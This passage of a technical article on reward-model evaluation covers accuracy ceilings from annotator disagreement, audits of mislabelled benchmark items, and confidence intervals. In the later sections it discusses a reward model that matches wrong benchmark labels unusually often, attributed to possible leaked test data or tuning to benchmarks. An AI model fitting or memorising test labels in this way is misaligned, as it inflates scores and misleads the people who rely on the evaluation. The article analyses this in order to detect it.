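| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Keeping only unanimous items raises the ceiling further. For an item with m = 0.84, three voters all agree with probability 0.597, and when they do, the label is the popular answer 99.3% of the time. A test set filtered this way, like the "golden set" in *RMB*, can therefore have a ceiling near 100% even though single votes on the same items are noisy. Some more contested items also pass the filter, and for those with m = 0.6, the label is the popular answer only 77% of the time.

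A reported ceiling is useful only if the labelling procedure is reported with it. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) defines separate evaluation protocols for single votes, majority labels and predictions of the whole vote distribution, and names the protocol in every results table because mixing protocols leads to inconsistencies.

### Why four labels per item tell more than three

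To narrow the range between the bounds, an evaluator has to learn how m varies from item to item. Three labels per item look as if they should help, since they separate unanimous items from two-to-one splits. But the share of unanimous items, u, is fixed by pairwise agreement. Three voters all agree with probability 1 − 3m(1 − m), and two voters agree with probability 1 − 2m(1 − m). Both depend on the same quantity, so over the whole dataset

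a = (1 + 2u) / 3

In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators gave binary labels in five languages, and their agreement figures follow this formula. In Danish, all three agreed on 84% of items and pairwise agreement was 0.89. In Norwegian, the figures were 65% and 0.77. A third label makes the estimate of *a* more precise but gives no information about the spread of *m* beyond what *a* already provides.

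With a fourth label per item, we can estimate how much m(1 − m) varies between items. Four voters split two against two with probability 6m²(1 − m)², and the average of this across items depends on that variation. With a = 0.73, about 11% of items would split evenly if m were the same everywhere, compared with 20% if all the disagreement came from items with no popular answer.

Suppose the observed rate is 15%. The lowest ceiling that fits both figures is 77.6%, which occurs when 34% of items are even splits and the rest have a majority share of 92%. The highest is 82.1%, which occurs when 27% of items are unanimous and the rest have a majority share of 75%. The fourth label therefore reduces the range from 11 points to 4.5. A fifth label adds no information of this kind, for the same reason as the third, but a sixth does.

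### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

The obvious estimate of the ceiling, the average observed majority share, is too high on average because chance partly determines which option leads in a small sample of votes. In this average, an item with a two-to-one vote counts as 67% and a unanimous item as 100%.

With few labels per item, the estimate of the highest achievable score is too high. For the three people flipping coins in the previous section, the estimate is 75%, although no model can do better than 50%. With five labels, it is still 69%. The error is smaller on items with a true majority share of 84%, where three labels give an estimate of 87% and five give 85%.

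With three labels per item, the naive estimate always equals (1 + a)/2, which is above the upper bound on the ceiling unless all annotators agree on every item. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the naive estimate is the majority agreement of 83.3%, but their true ceiling can be no higher than 79% if pairwise agreement is really 66.7%.

Inoshita measured the same bias in simulated emotion labels with seven categories, where the true ceiling was 73.9%. The naive estimate was 7.2 points too high with three labels per item and 4.4 too high with five. In 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 items each, the naive estimate's 95% confidence interval never contained the true ceiling, because the interval reflected only how much the estimate varied between samples of items and not the bias.

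Splitting the annotators avoids this problem. For each item, the evaluator randomly divides the annotators into two groups, uses the first group's majority vote as a prediction, and scores it against the individual votes of the second. The first group acts as a model without access to the second group's votes, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This estimate is too low on average because a small group sometimes picks the less popular answer.

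With five annotators, three in the first group and two in the second, the split gives 79% on items with m = 0.84 and the correct 50% on coin flips. The ceiling lies between this estimate and the naive one. With three annotators, the split gives only the pairwise agreement. Averaging over all possible splits makes the estimate more stable. Inoshita also scores the model under test only against the second group's votes, so the same noise does not affect both the ceiling and the score.

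A beta-binomial fit replaces the bracket with one number, at the price of an assumption. It assumes that the share of people who prefer the first answer follows a beta distribution across items. If the order of the answers is random, this distribution is symmetric and has one parameter, α. A small α means that most items are nearly unanimous, and a large one means that most are close to even. The fit can use pairwise agreement alone:

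α = (1 − a) / (2a − 1)

C = 1/2 + 1 / (α · 4^α · B(α, α))

B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, a is 2/3, so α and B are both 1 and the ceiling is 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%. For a = 0.73, α is about 0.59 and the ceiling is about 80%.

Two or three labels per item are too few to test whether the beta distribution fits, but four allow a simple check. At a = 0.73, the fitted distribution predicts that about 15% of items will split two against two. If the observed rate is very different, the 80% figure is unreliable.

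A separate model of annotator behaviour gives a similar result. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that answer quality is normally distributed. They calculate how often a label favours the better answer, which is E[m] under these assumptions. The table adds the corresponding pairwise agreement and upper bound for each of their figures.

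| Variance of the quality difference | Pairwise agreement | Ceiling | Upper bound from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 67.5% | 71% |
| 2 | 64% | 72.5% | 76% |
| 4 | 70% | 77.8% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 84.3% | 87% |

Sun and colleagues match these ceilings to the variance of a single answer's score, multiplied by the square of the annotators' sensitivity. Recalculating the ceilings shows that they correspond to the variance of the difference between two answers' scores, on the same scale. In every row, the ceiling is about 70% of the way from the lower bound to the upper bound, which would put it at roughly 80% for a = 0.73.

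The estimation method can determine whether a model appears to have room to improve. On GoEmotions, a set of texts with about three emotion labels each, Inoshita estimated how much of one classifier's error came from disagreement that no model could predict. The estimates ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and whether it first removed annotation noise. Inoshita claims only that the share is at least about 33%.

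### Uncertainty from the sample of items

Pairwise agreement is an estimate. If two annotators label each of 200 items and agree on 73%, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 200), or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 79%. Putting these values into the formula gives an upper bound between about 79% and 88%. Since the lower bound is the agreement rate itself, the data are compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 67% to 88%.

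With 2,000 items, the upper bound would be between 82% and 85%. The lower and upper bounds would still be about 11 points apart, and narrowing that gap takes more labels per item. The calculation also assumes a large pool of annotators. If the same two people labelled everything, another pair could produce a different result, and the interval does not include that uncertainty.

A rough estimate of the ceiling is good enough when the best model scores far below it. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking, labeled by a language model that listened to the audio. Checking a sample of 197 clips against one human listener gave an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. The paper calls this a label-noise ceiling but warns against treating it as a hard limit. Three of the listener's judgments later turned out to be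 wrong. The best detector scored 86.1%, so it would still be well below the ceiling even if the estimate were off by several points. For a detector at 96%, the same estimate would be too uncertain to show whether it could still improve.

### How label noise shrinks gaps

Noisy labels reduce the differences between models as well as the maximum score. On an item with majority share m, switching from the less popular answer to the more popular one raises the chance of matching a vote from 1 − m to m, a gain of 2m − 1. Let ΔA be the difference in how often two models pick the majority answer. The expected gap on the leaderboard is then

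observed gap = E[ΔA · (2m − 1)]

At m = 0.84, the factor is 0.68, so a 3-point gap in how often two models pick the popular answer appears as about 2 points, or 2.6 points with majority-of-three labels. Detecting a 2-point gap takes more than twice as many items as detecting a 3-point gap (see the section on testing whether two models differ).

The more annotators disagree on an item, the more the measured gap between two models shrinks, from not at all on unanimous items to completely on even splits. If two models differ by 3 points on every type of item, the expected measured gap is 3 × (2C − 1), which is between 1.4 and 2.0 points when a = 0.73.

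Uneven gaps can reverse the order of two models, so that the one that sides with the majority less often ranks higher on the leaderboard. Suppose half the items are unanimous and the other half have a majority share of 60%. Model X picks the majority answer on 90% of the unanimous items and 60% of the contested ones, while model Y does so on 84% and 70%. Y sides with the majority more often overall, 77% of the time against 75% for X. But X scores 71% against single votes and Y scores 69%, because siding with the majority adds little to the score on contested items. Someone who cares most about clear mistakes may prefer to give contested items less weight in this way.

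If m is roughly constant, the same reasoning converts a score into the rate at which the model picks the majority answer. At m = 0.84, a score of 78% implies a rate of (0.78 − 0.16)/0.68 ≈ 91%. The conversion is only a rough guide unless we know something about how m varies.

### Scores above the ceiling

The ceiling limits expected accuracy, so a model can exceed it slightly by luck on a finite test set. Inoshita treats an excess larger than the uncertainty in both the score and the ceiling as a sign of one of three problems: the ceiling estimate is too low, test labels have leaked, or the score and the ceiling refer to different labelling procedures. Inoshita never counts such an excess as evidence of superhuman performance.

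An underestimated ceiling is the first thing to check for, because the mistake is easy to make. Pairwise agreement gives the lowest possible value for the ceiling. Splitting annotators into small groups and comparing them also gives an estimate that is too low, and a ceiling estimated from 200 items may be several points off.

Leaked labels are a more serious problem. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) suggests that a score close to the bound, not only above it, may be a sign that the model trained directly on the test set. When the labels are human votes, the evaluator can test for this by collecting new votes on the same items from the same annotator pool. A model that has not seen the old votes should match both sets equally often, apart from sampling error, while one that has memorised them will match the new votes less often,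 especially on contested items, where individual votes are unpredictable.

Even without a data leak, a model can score above the agreement rate between experts if that rate was measured on different annotators from those who labelled the test data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that label recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On a dataset called TUAB, their accuracy exceeded the usual agreement between experts. According to the paper, this is possible because one team of raters labelled TUAB, and a model can learn that team's judgment, even on recordings where other experts would disagree. The relevant ceiling then depends on the team's consistency with itself, which is usually higher than agreement between experts. On AutoTUAB, a related dataset where ordinary agreement levels should apply according to the paper, the models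 came close to the top of the 82–88% range reported for experts.

The choice of annotator can change a score greatly, even within one small group. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged when an AI agent should act and when it should ask the user first. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with them varied by up to 25.3 points depending on which student was the reference. The ranking of the ten models was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. A ceiling from one group of annotators is therefore a poor guide to scores against another group, even when both groups rank the models in nearly the same way.

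Some researchers treat high agreement as evidence that a model is better than people. Xu and colleagues check whether a model's agreement with combined human labels exceeds their upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy. With a = 0.73, that bound is about 85%, so a model that matches 90% of majority-of-three labels would pass. A 90% match is possible because the ceiling for such labels can be as high as 93%.

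A model that passes the test outperforms one average annotator, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. A reward model trained on votes from people similar to the annotators may have learned the same biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and would then repeat the annotators' mistakes more often than it corrected them.

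## Finding wrong labels in benchmarks that name a right answer

Benchmarks that avoid human votes also have a ceiling below 100%, because some of their labels are wrong. RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench take most of their labels from unit tests, answer keys, programs that check a constraint, or errors that a language model inserted on purpose. Each of these methods tests something narrower than which answer is better, so it can work as designed and still label the worse answer as better.

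If a share e of the pairs have the wrong label, and a share s have two equally good answers, a model that always recognises the better answer has an expected score of

1 − e − s/2

With 4% wrong labels and 4% toss-ups, the highest score a model can reach through good judgment alone is 94%, because it misses the wrong labels and, on average, half the toss-ups. This differs slightly from the agreement ceiling defined earlier, since a model could score higher by learning the labelling mistakes.

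### How mechanical labels go wrong

Land and Bikel found in their audit that the unit tests used to label code sometimes miss the failing case. For example, one RewardBench prompt asks for a Rust function that averages the integers from n to m and rounds to the nearest whole number. The "chosen" code computes (m + n) / 2, which in Rust discards the fraction, while the "rejected" code computes (m + n + 1) / 2, which rounds correctly. The next three examples also come from their audit.

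Benchmarks that reuse old answer keys can inherit their mistakes. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The original textbook answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice collection that reused the problem, lists 198.7 as the correct answer. JudgeBench copied that key, so although both answers in its pair are wrong, the one that matches the key counts as correct.

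For RM-Bench's chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote the right answers, and a language model created the wrong ones by inserting factual errors. The benchmark also has short and long versions of each answer. One prompt is a request for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. In one of its answer pairs, the "chosen" answer is a single sentence that restates the task and includes no code, while the "rejected" answer contains a working program.

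Some answers labeled "rejected" in RewardBench's Chat Hard section are responses to a slightly different prompt. If the two prompts are too similar, the rejected answer may fit both. For example, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The rejected answer suggests a glue stick, a hotter bed and slower printing, while the "chosen" one recommends a smooth surface and a compatible material.

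### The item response theory audit

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions from the same table of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel treated 114 language models, six of them reward models, as the test-takers and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks as the questions. Four of the benchmarks are those above, and the other three contain factual multiple-choice questions. Land and Bikel left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too similar to another model's.

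They first removed 137 items on which the most common response was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. That left 19,164 items. For each one, a curve with four parameters describes how the chance of matching the label depends on a model's ability θ:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how steeply the curve changes around that point. The lower limit c is the match rate of very weak models, often close to chance, and the upper limit d is the match rate of very strong ones. d should be close to 1 if the label is right and close to 0 if it is wrong, because stronger models should match a wrong label less often.

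Take a pair with a = 4, b = 0 and c = 0.5, and three models of low, average and high ability.

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the label if d = 1 | 51% | 75% | 99% |
| Chance of matching the label if d = 0 | 49% | 25% | 1% |

If the weak model matches the label and the other two do not, this result has a probability of about 0.001 under the first curve (0.51 × 0.25 × 0.01) and about 0.36 under the second (0.49 × 0.75 × 0.99). The responses therefore fit a wrong label much better than a correct one.

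The audit makes this comparison for every item. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success correlated positively with success on the rest of the subset. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0, letting a, b and c adjust each time. Each item's score is the difference in average log-likelihood between the two fits. The 874 items with positive scores, about 5%, form the review queue, with the highest scores first.

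Fitting d freely and looking for low values is simpler but less reliable. Most estimates are almost exactly 0 or 1, so it is hard to rank items within each group. The fit can also converge to a poor solution, as it did for one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item, where it returned d = 0.73.

### How far to trust the flags

Land and Bikel checked the queue by having GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for the labelled answer and for the leading alternative, then classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. Among the top 200 items, 95% of those not classified as subjective had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong or subjective labels. The share was 92.7% in the top half of the queue, which implies about 69% in the lower half.

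These percentages measure agreement between language models. An item enters the queue because strong models reject its label, and then another strong model judges whether they were right. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 barely changed the ranking, so its responses did not determine the result. Biases that strong models share would still affect both steps. Land and Bikel also read every item with a score above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes defended a label that they considered subjective.

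GPQA Diamond shows how a correct label can be flagged for review. Experts wrote its questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. The method still flagged six of 165 questions, apparently because weak models answered more or less at random while strong ones gave the same plausible wrong answer. Responses alone are not enough to distinguish that pattern from a labelling error.

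The queue also misses many errors. About 3% of unflagged items were wrong or subjective by the same standard. With about 18,300 unflagged items, that is roughly 550 problem items, compared with about 710 in the queue, so more than 40% of all problem items would be outside the queue.

The filter removes some of the clearest errors before curve fitting. Every generative model rejected the label on 27 of the removed items. In their notes, Land and Bikel classify 22 of these labels as wrong and five as subjective.

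An evaluator with fewer resources can get most of the benefit by ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the label. Of the top 200 items under that rule, 91.5% had wrong labels, and 79% of the top 874 had wrong labels or were subjective. The more elaborate method also needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29, and 71% with seven, which is slightly worse than the simple rule.

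### Flag rates by subset

The table gives the labelling rule, the number of items audited and the share flagged. The percentages use only the items left after filtering.

| Subset | Basis of the label | Items audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | Mostly which model had the higher win rate on another benchmark, then a hand check | 280 | 13% |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | GPT-4 scores, or which prompt the answer was written for, then a hand check | 443 | 10% |
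| RewardBench Safety | Whether the answer rightly refuses or complies, with a hand check | 583 | 4% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | Unit tests for code; reference solutions against incorrect ones for mathematics | 1,346 | Under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | Agreement between two language models | 380 of 475 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | A program that checks the constraint | 112 of 160 | 21% |
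| RewardBench 2 Math | Majority vote among answers, then a hand check | 149 of 183 | 9% |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | A language model with a rubric, about half checked by hand | 337 of 450 | 7% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 407 of 495 | 10% |
| RM-Bench Chat (Easy, Normal, Hard) | Inserted factual errors, then a hand check | 1,106 of 1,161 | 15%, 13%, 32% |
| RM-Bench Code (Easy, Normal, Hard) | Unit tests | 1,830 of 2,052 | 10%, 12%, 12% |
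| RM-Bench Math (Easy, Normal, Hard) | Match with a known answer | 4,217 of 4,761 | 2%, 1%, 3% |
| RM-Bench Safety (Easy, Normal, Hard) | Whether the answer rightly refuses or complies, with a hand check | 3,171 of 3,969 | 6%, 5%, 5% |
| JudgeBench Knowledge | MMLU-Pro's answer key, then a language model check | 102 of 154 | 14% |

The published sizes for RM-Bench count nine pairs per prompt, because each prompt has three styles of right answer and three styles of wrong answer. The audit covers 86% of these pairs, 2,652 of the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, and 79% of RewardBench 2 outside the Ties domain, which it omits. The missing items were absent before the filtering described above, and their error rate may differ from that of the items covered.

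Filtering affects the percentages too. RewardBench Chat has 26 flagged items, which is 13% of the 196 that remained after filtering but 9% of the 280 audited. Every model agreed with the label on most of the removed items, so those labels are probably right.

The 32% for RM-Bench's Hard chat pairs has two possible explanations. All three levels use the same prompts, so a mistake in the original pair should appear at every level. The extra flags on Hard must come from style, because that level sets a shorter or plainer right answer against a longer or more polished wrong one. Strong models may be choosing the wrong answer for its style, which is the weakness the benchmark is meant to expose, or the short answer may have lost so much content that it really is worse. When Land and Bikel read the pairs, they often found that the short answer was worse. Of the 27 items that every generative model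 missed, 15 come from this subset, and in most of them the "chosen" answer is a single sentence.

The flags in Precise Instruction Following partly reflect a disagreement about the task. The audit's prompt asked the generative models to judge overall quality, while the labels record whether an answer met the constraint. An answer can meet the constraint literally but serve the user's purpose badly, in which case the label is right about the constraint and wrong about overall quality.

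These rates give a rough estimate of the highest score a model with good judgment could get. In the five audited RewardBench 2 domains, 10% of the items are flagged. If 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the others are wrong or subjective, as across all seven benchmarks, about 11% of the items have a problem. The limit would then be about 89% if all those labels are wrong, or about 95% if all are toss-ups. The Skywork model score quoted earlier, 84.1, is somewhat below that range. For the original RewardBench, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly 95% to 98%, so older models that score 94 or 95% there may have almost no way to improve their scores except by matching wrong labels.

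### The recheck that found one disagreement in fifty

An earlier human check of RewardBench gave a much more favourable result. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on 40 base models and took the ten best. They sampled 50 of the items that those ten missed most and collected three judgments on each from senior PhD students in language processing. The majority judgment matched the published label on 49 of the 50 items (98%).

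With so few items, the 95% interval runs from about 90% to 99.6% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples and proportions near 100%). The result is therefore only barely compatible with a 10% rate of wrong labels among these items. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain at most one wrong label about 3% of the time.

Capable models tend to miss items with wrong labels, so their misses are a good place to find errors. The models in this study had at most about 10 billion parameters, though, and they also missed many items that were simply difficult. Land and Bikel look for a narrower pattern, in which stronger models reject a label that weaker ones accept. RewardBench's overall flag rate of 4% is also lower than that of the newer benchmarks, so the 98% is weak evidence about RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench.

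Differences between the judges may explain the rest. The students' majority vote produced one preferred answer per item, and when neither answer is clearly better, that answer has an even chance of matching the label. GPT-5.4 could call such an item subjective, which counts towards the 81%. Ahrabian and colleagues do not say whether the students could see the published label. Seeing it would have raised agreement. People can also miss a bug that a strong language model catches, and language models can share a preference for detail that people do not have.

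A direct comparison would take little work. Three people could judge the 86 RewardBench items that the audit flagged alongside 86 unflagged ones, without seeing the labels or knowing which items were flagged. They would need the option to call two answers equal. Until someone does this, RewardBench's error rate remains uncertain. Based on the two studies, it is probably between 1% and 6%.

### What language model arbitrators can establish

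HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, has a test set of 8,552 pairs labelled by crowdworkers. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in it by comparing each pair with similar ones. They measured how much a language model's probability for the recorded choice changed when a neighbouring pair and its label were added to the prompt as an example. They then took the 450 pairs with the most unusual changes, matched each with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether either label was objectively wrong.

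Gemini found 191 wrong labels. Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three arbitrators agreed that 118 labels were wrong, and all three agreed on 38. Gemini had accepted about 20 of the 118, so at least one other arbitrator agreed with roughly half of Gemini's 191 findings.

The arbitrators largely disagree about which labels are wrong, not just how many. Gemini reported a wrong label in 38% of the comparisons, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, and any two of them agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how strict each model is, but if the models differed only in strictness, any two would agree on at least 87%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 53% to 57%, and the average kappa implied by these figures is only about 0.2.

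Agreement from other models only partly supports the findings. Three more models disagreed with the recorded label in 73% to 83% of the 191 cases where Gemini judged it wrong, and in 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous ones, compared with 35% to 39% on the full test set. However, they also rejected 53% to 61% of the suspicious labels that Gemini had accepted. Song and colleagues collected no new human labels, and they acknowledge that language models may agree because they share assumptions.

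The arbitrators saw only a small part of the test set, so the 191 doesn't estimate its total number of errors either. When Song and colleagues picked pairs at random instead, Gemini still marked the label wrong 18.4% of the time. At that rate, it would mark about 1,570 labels wrong across the test set. Many of these could be ordinary differences in preference, since an average majority share of 82% would put 18% of single votes in the minority.

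Arbitration is most convincing when the arbitrator gives a reason that someone else can check. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The crowdworker preferred an answer that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends a bus or an Uber. Anyone can see why that label is wrong. When the arbitrator's reason is that one helpful answer is slightly clearer than another, its verdict is just one more vote from a judge that may not resemble the users.

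### When wrong labels favour one model

If all models matched wrong labels equally often, label errors would lower every score and shrink the gaps between models, much as noisy votes do, without favouring any model. Land and Bikel tested this assumption on the preference benchmarks. Five of the six reward models matched flagged labels about as often as ordinary language models did. The sixth, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, had the 78% match rate mentioned in the first section, compared with 38% for its peers.

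A difference that large can decide a ranking. If the same rates apply on RewardBench 2, where about 10% of items are flagged, those items alone give the Skywork model a 4-point advantage over its peers (0.10 × (78 − 38)). Most neighbouring models in the ranking given earlier are less than 1.5 points apart.

Leaked benchmark material, one of the two explanations given there, is plausible because the model learned from 40 million preference pairs drawn from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same material. Its developers have not released the training data, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. Tuning to the benchmarks could have the same effect, because selecting data or checkpoints by benchmark score favours those that lead the model to match the labels, including the wrong ones.

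The Skywork model may also have learned a labelling rule that the benchmarks happen to use, such as preferring any answer that meets a constraint literally. Land and Bikel grant that this could produce high agreement. They think a general weakness of reward models is an unlikely cause, since the other five models show no sign of it. The Skywork model also does not match wrong labels unusually often on the factual multiple-choice benchmarks, which suggests that the cause is specific to preference data.

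Labels flagged by mistake explain little of the difference. Even if 19% of the flagged labels were right and the Skywork model matched all of them, it would still have to match 73% of the rest to reach 78% overall.

To help distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could write new prompts, apply the same labelling rules, and find the items where the rules give the wrong answer. A model that had learned the rules, whether from its data or through selection, should still match these errors more often than its peers do, while one that had memorised the old items should match them about as often as its peers.

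### Repairing, dropping and keeping items

A flag is a reason to read the item, and the right action depends on what the reader finds.

| Result of the review | Action |
|---|---|
| A repeatable check, such as running the code, shows that the "rejected" answer is right and the "chosen" one is wrong | Repair the label |
| Both answers are right, both are wrong, or neither is clearly better | Drop the item, or replace one of the answers |
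| The right answer depends on a convention that the prompt leaves open | Rewrite the prompt, or drop the item |
| The label is right and strong models share a mistake | Keep the item |
| The label records a preference and no fact settles it | Keep the vote and collect more |

Dropping every flagged item without reading it is a poor shortcut because it removes difficult items with correct labels, like the six from GPQA Diamond, which are especially useful for telling strong models apart. In the HH-RLHF audit, Gemini found no wrong label in 276 of the 448 comparisons for which all three arbitrators gave a valid verdict, so deleting flagged items automatically would have removed more acceptable labels than faulty ones.

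Reviewing only items flagged because strong models missed them biases the corrections in those models' favour. Each correction tends to raise their scores, while wrong labels that they happen to match stay in place. Adding a random sample of unflagged items to the review lets the evaluator estimate how many of these wrong labels remain. Reviewers should not know which items were flagged or which answer each model chose. The evaluator can also exclude the models being compared from the panel that flags items.

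In RM-Bench, one faulty answer can affect several pairs. One prompt asks for 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as a fraction, and its "chosen" answers copy the expression incorrectly. This prompt accounts for four of the 27 items that every generative model missed. For this prompt, the evaluator should correct the original answer and rebuild all nine pairs. If shortening an answer introduced the error, only the pairs with the short version need to change.

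Publishing scores on both the original and the corrected labels shows how much the corrections affect the comparison. Song and colleagues did this for four versions of one model, trained on HH-RLHF data that they had cleaned in different ways. On the original test labels, the versions scored between 68.45% and 68.96%. After the team used Gemini's judgments to reverse 142 labels and remove 49 pairs, the versions scored between 69.18% and 69.77%. All four gained between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and their order stayed the same.

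## Confidence intervals for one model's score

A reward model that matches 772 of 1,000 labels has an accuracy of 77.2%. On another 1,000 items collected in the same way, the same checkpoint might match 760 or 785. The standard error is the standard deviation a score would show if someone repeated the measurement under stated conditions. Here each repetition draws new items with new labels and tests the same checkpoint. If the items are independent, then

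SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. For 772 out of 1,000, this gives √(0.772 × 0.228 / 1,000), or 1.33 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

### Normal, Wilson and bootstrap intervals

The normal interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, which here runs from 74.6% to 79.8%. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole population of such items. Miller (2024) justifies the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed.

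The approximation is poor when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%. A model that gets 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero by this formula, as if 20 items could prove that it never makes a mistake. Wilson's interval avoids the problem. It contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error comes from the candidate accuracy and not from the observed one. With z = 1.96,

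centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The table compares the two intervals for two made-up results and two results from RewardBench 2.

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 items | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 37.2% of 160 items (QRM-Gemma-2-27B, Precise Instruction Following) | 29.7% to 44.7% | 30.1% to 44.9% |
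| 98.4% of 495 items (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Focus) | 97.3% to 99.5% | 96.9% to 99.2% |
| 772 of 1,000 items | 74.6% to 79.8% | 74.5% to 79.7% |

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A program draws n items from the test set with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. For plain accuracy, this gives nearly the same interval as the normal formula and has the same weakness. If the model got all 20 items right, every resample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated.

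Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small test sets for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. Wilson's interval came close to 95% even with very few items, as did a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all accuracies are equally likely. After S right and F wrong answers, this Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, which for 20 out of 20 gives 83.9% to 99.9%.

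Bowyer and his co-authors accept the normal interval for benchmarks with thousands of items, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small ones. Many subsets of reward model benchmarks are small. Ties, for example, has 102 items, so the upper end of a normal interval passes 100% once the score exceeds about 96.4%. Wilson's interval is a sensible default for any subset with fewer than a few hundred items and for any score above about 95%. It takes one line of code with the Python library SciPy and works just as well on large sets.

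### Label noise is already in the interval

When each label is one person's vote, as in PPE, the confidence interval already includes the uncertainty from annotator disagreement. Widening the interval to allow for a measured disagreement rate would count that disagreement twice.

For one item, let q be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator votes for the answer the model scored higher. The average of q over items is the expected accuracy p, and the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

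p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part comes from the choice of items, because more annotators agree with the model's answer on some items than on others. The second comes from the choice of annotator for each item. Miller uses the same split for randomness in a language model's own answers, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

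If the majority share is 0.84 on each of 1,000 items and a model picks the popular answer on 90% of them, the probability q that it matches the label is 0.84 on those items and 0.16 on the rest, so its expected accuracy is 77.2%. The label part of the variance is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, and the item part is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.68² = 0.042. Their sum is 0.176, which equals 0.772 × 0.228. The ordinary standard error of 1.33 points therefore already includes the label noise, which accounts for 76% of the variance. Adding a second label term would raise the standard error to 1.76 points, about a third too high.

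If the items stay fixed and only the votes are new, the score has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points. This figure does not depend on which answers the model picks, because q(1 − q) is the same for 0.84 and 0.16. The difference between the scores on two rounds of votes has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. In the earlier test for leaked labels, where the evaluator collects new votes on old items, a drop of up to about 3 points would therefore be unremarkable at this sample size.

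Collecting several votes per item reduces the label part of the variance but not the item part. If each of the 1,000 items has three votes and the score is the share of all 3,000 votes that the model matches, the standard error is √((0.042 + 0.134/3) / 1,000), or 0.93 points. Entering n = 3,000 in the ordinary formula gives 0.77, which is too small because it treats the three votes on each item as if they came from three independent items. If a benchmark stores only the majority vote for each item, the ordinary formula applies unchanged because there is one result per item.

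All this assumes that noise is independent across labels, so the interval does not cover systematic labelling errors, such as those from a faulty answer key.

### The RewardBench 2 average

The final score on RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, so its standard error depends on the error in each domain:

SE of the average = (1/6) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²)

The table applies this to QRM-Gemma-2-27B, with the scores and domain sizes that Malik and colleagues report.

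| Domain | Items | Score | Standard error (points) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 78.5 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 37.2 | 3.8 | 32% |
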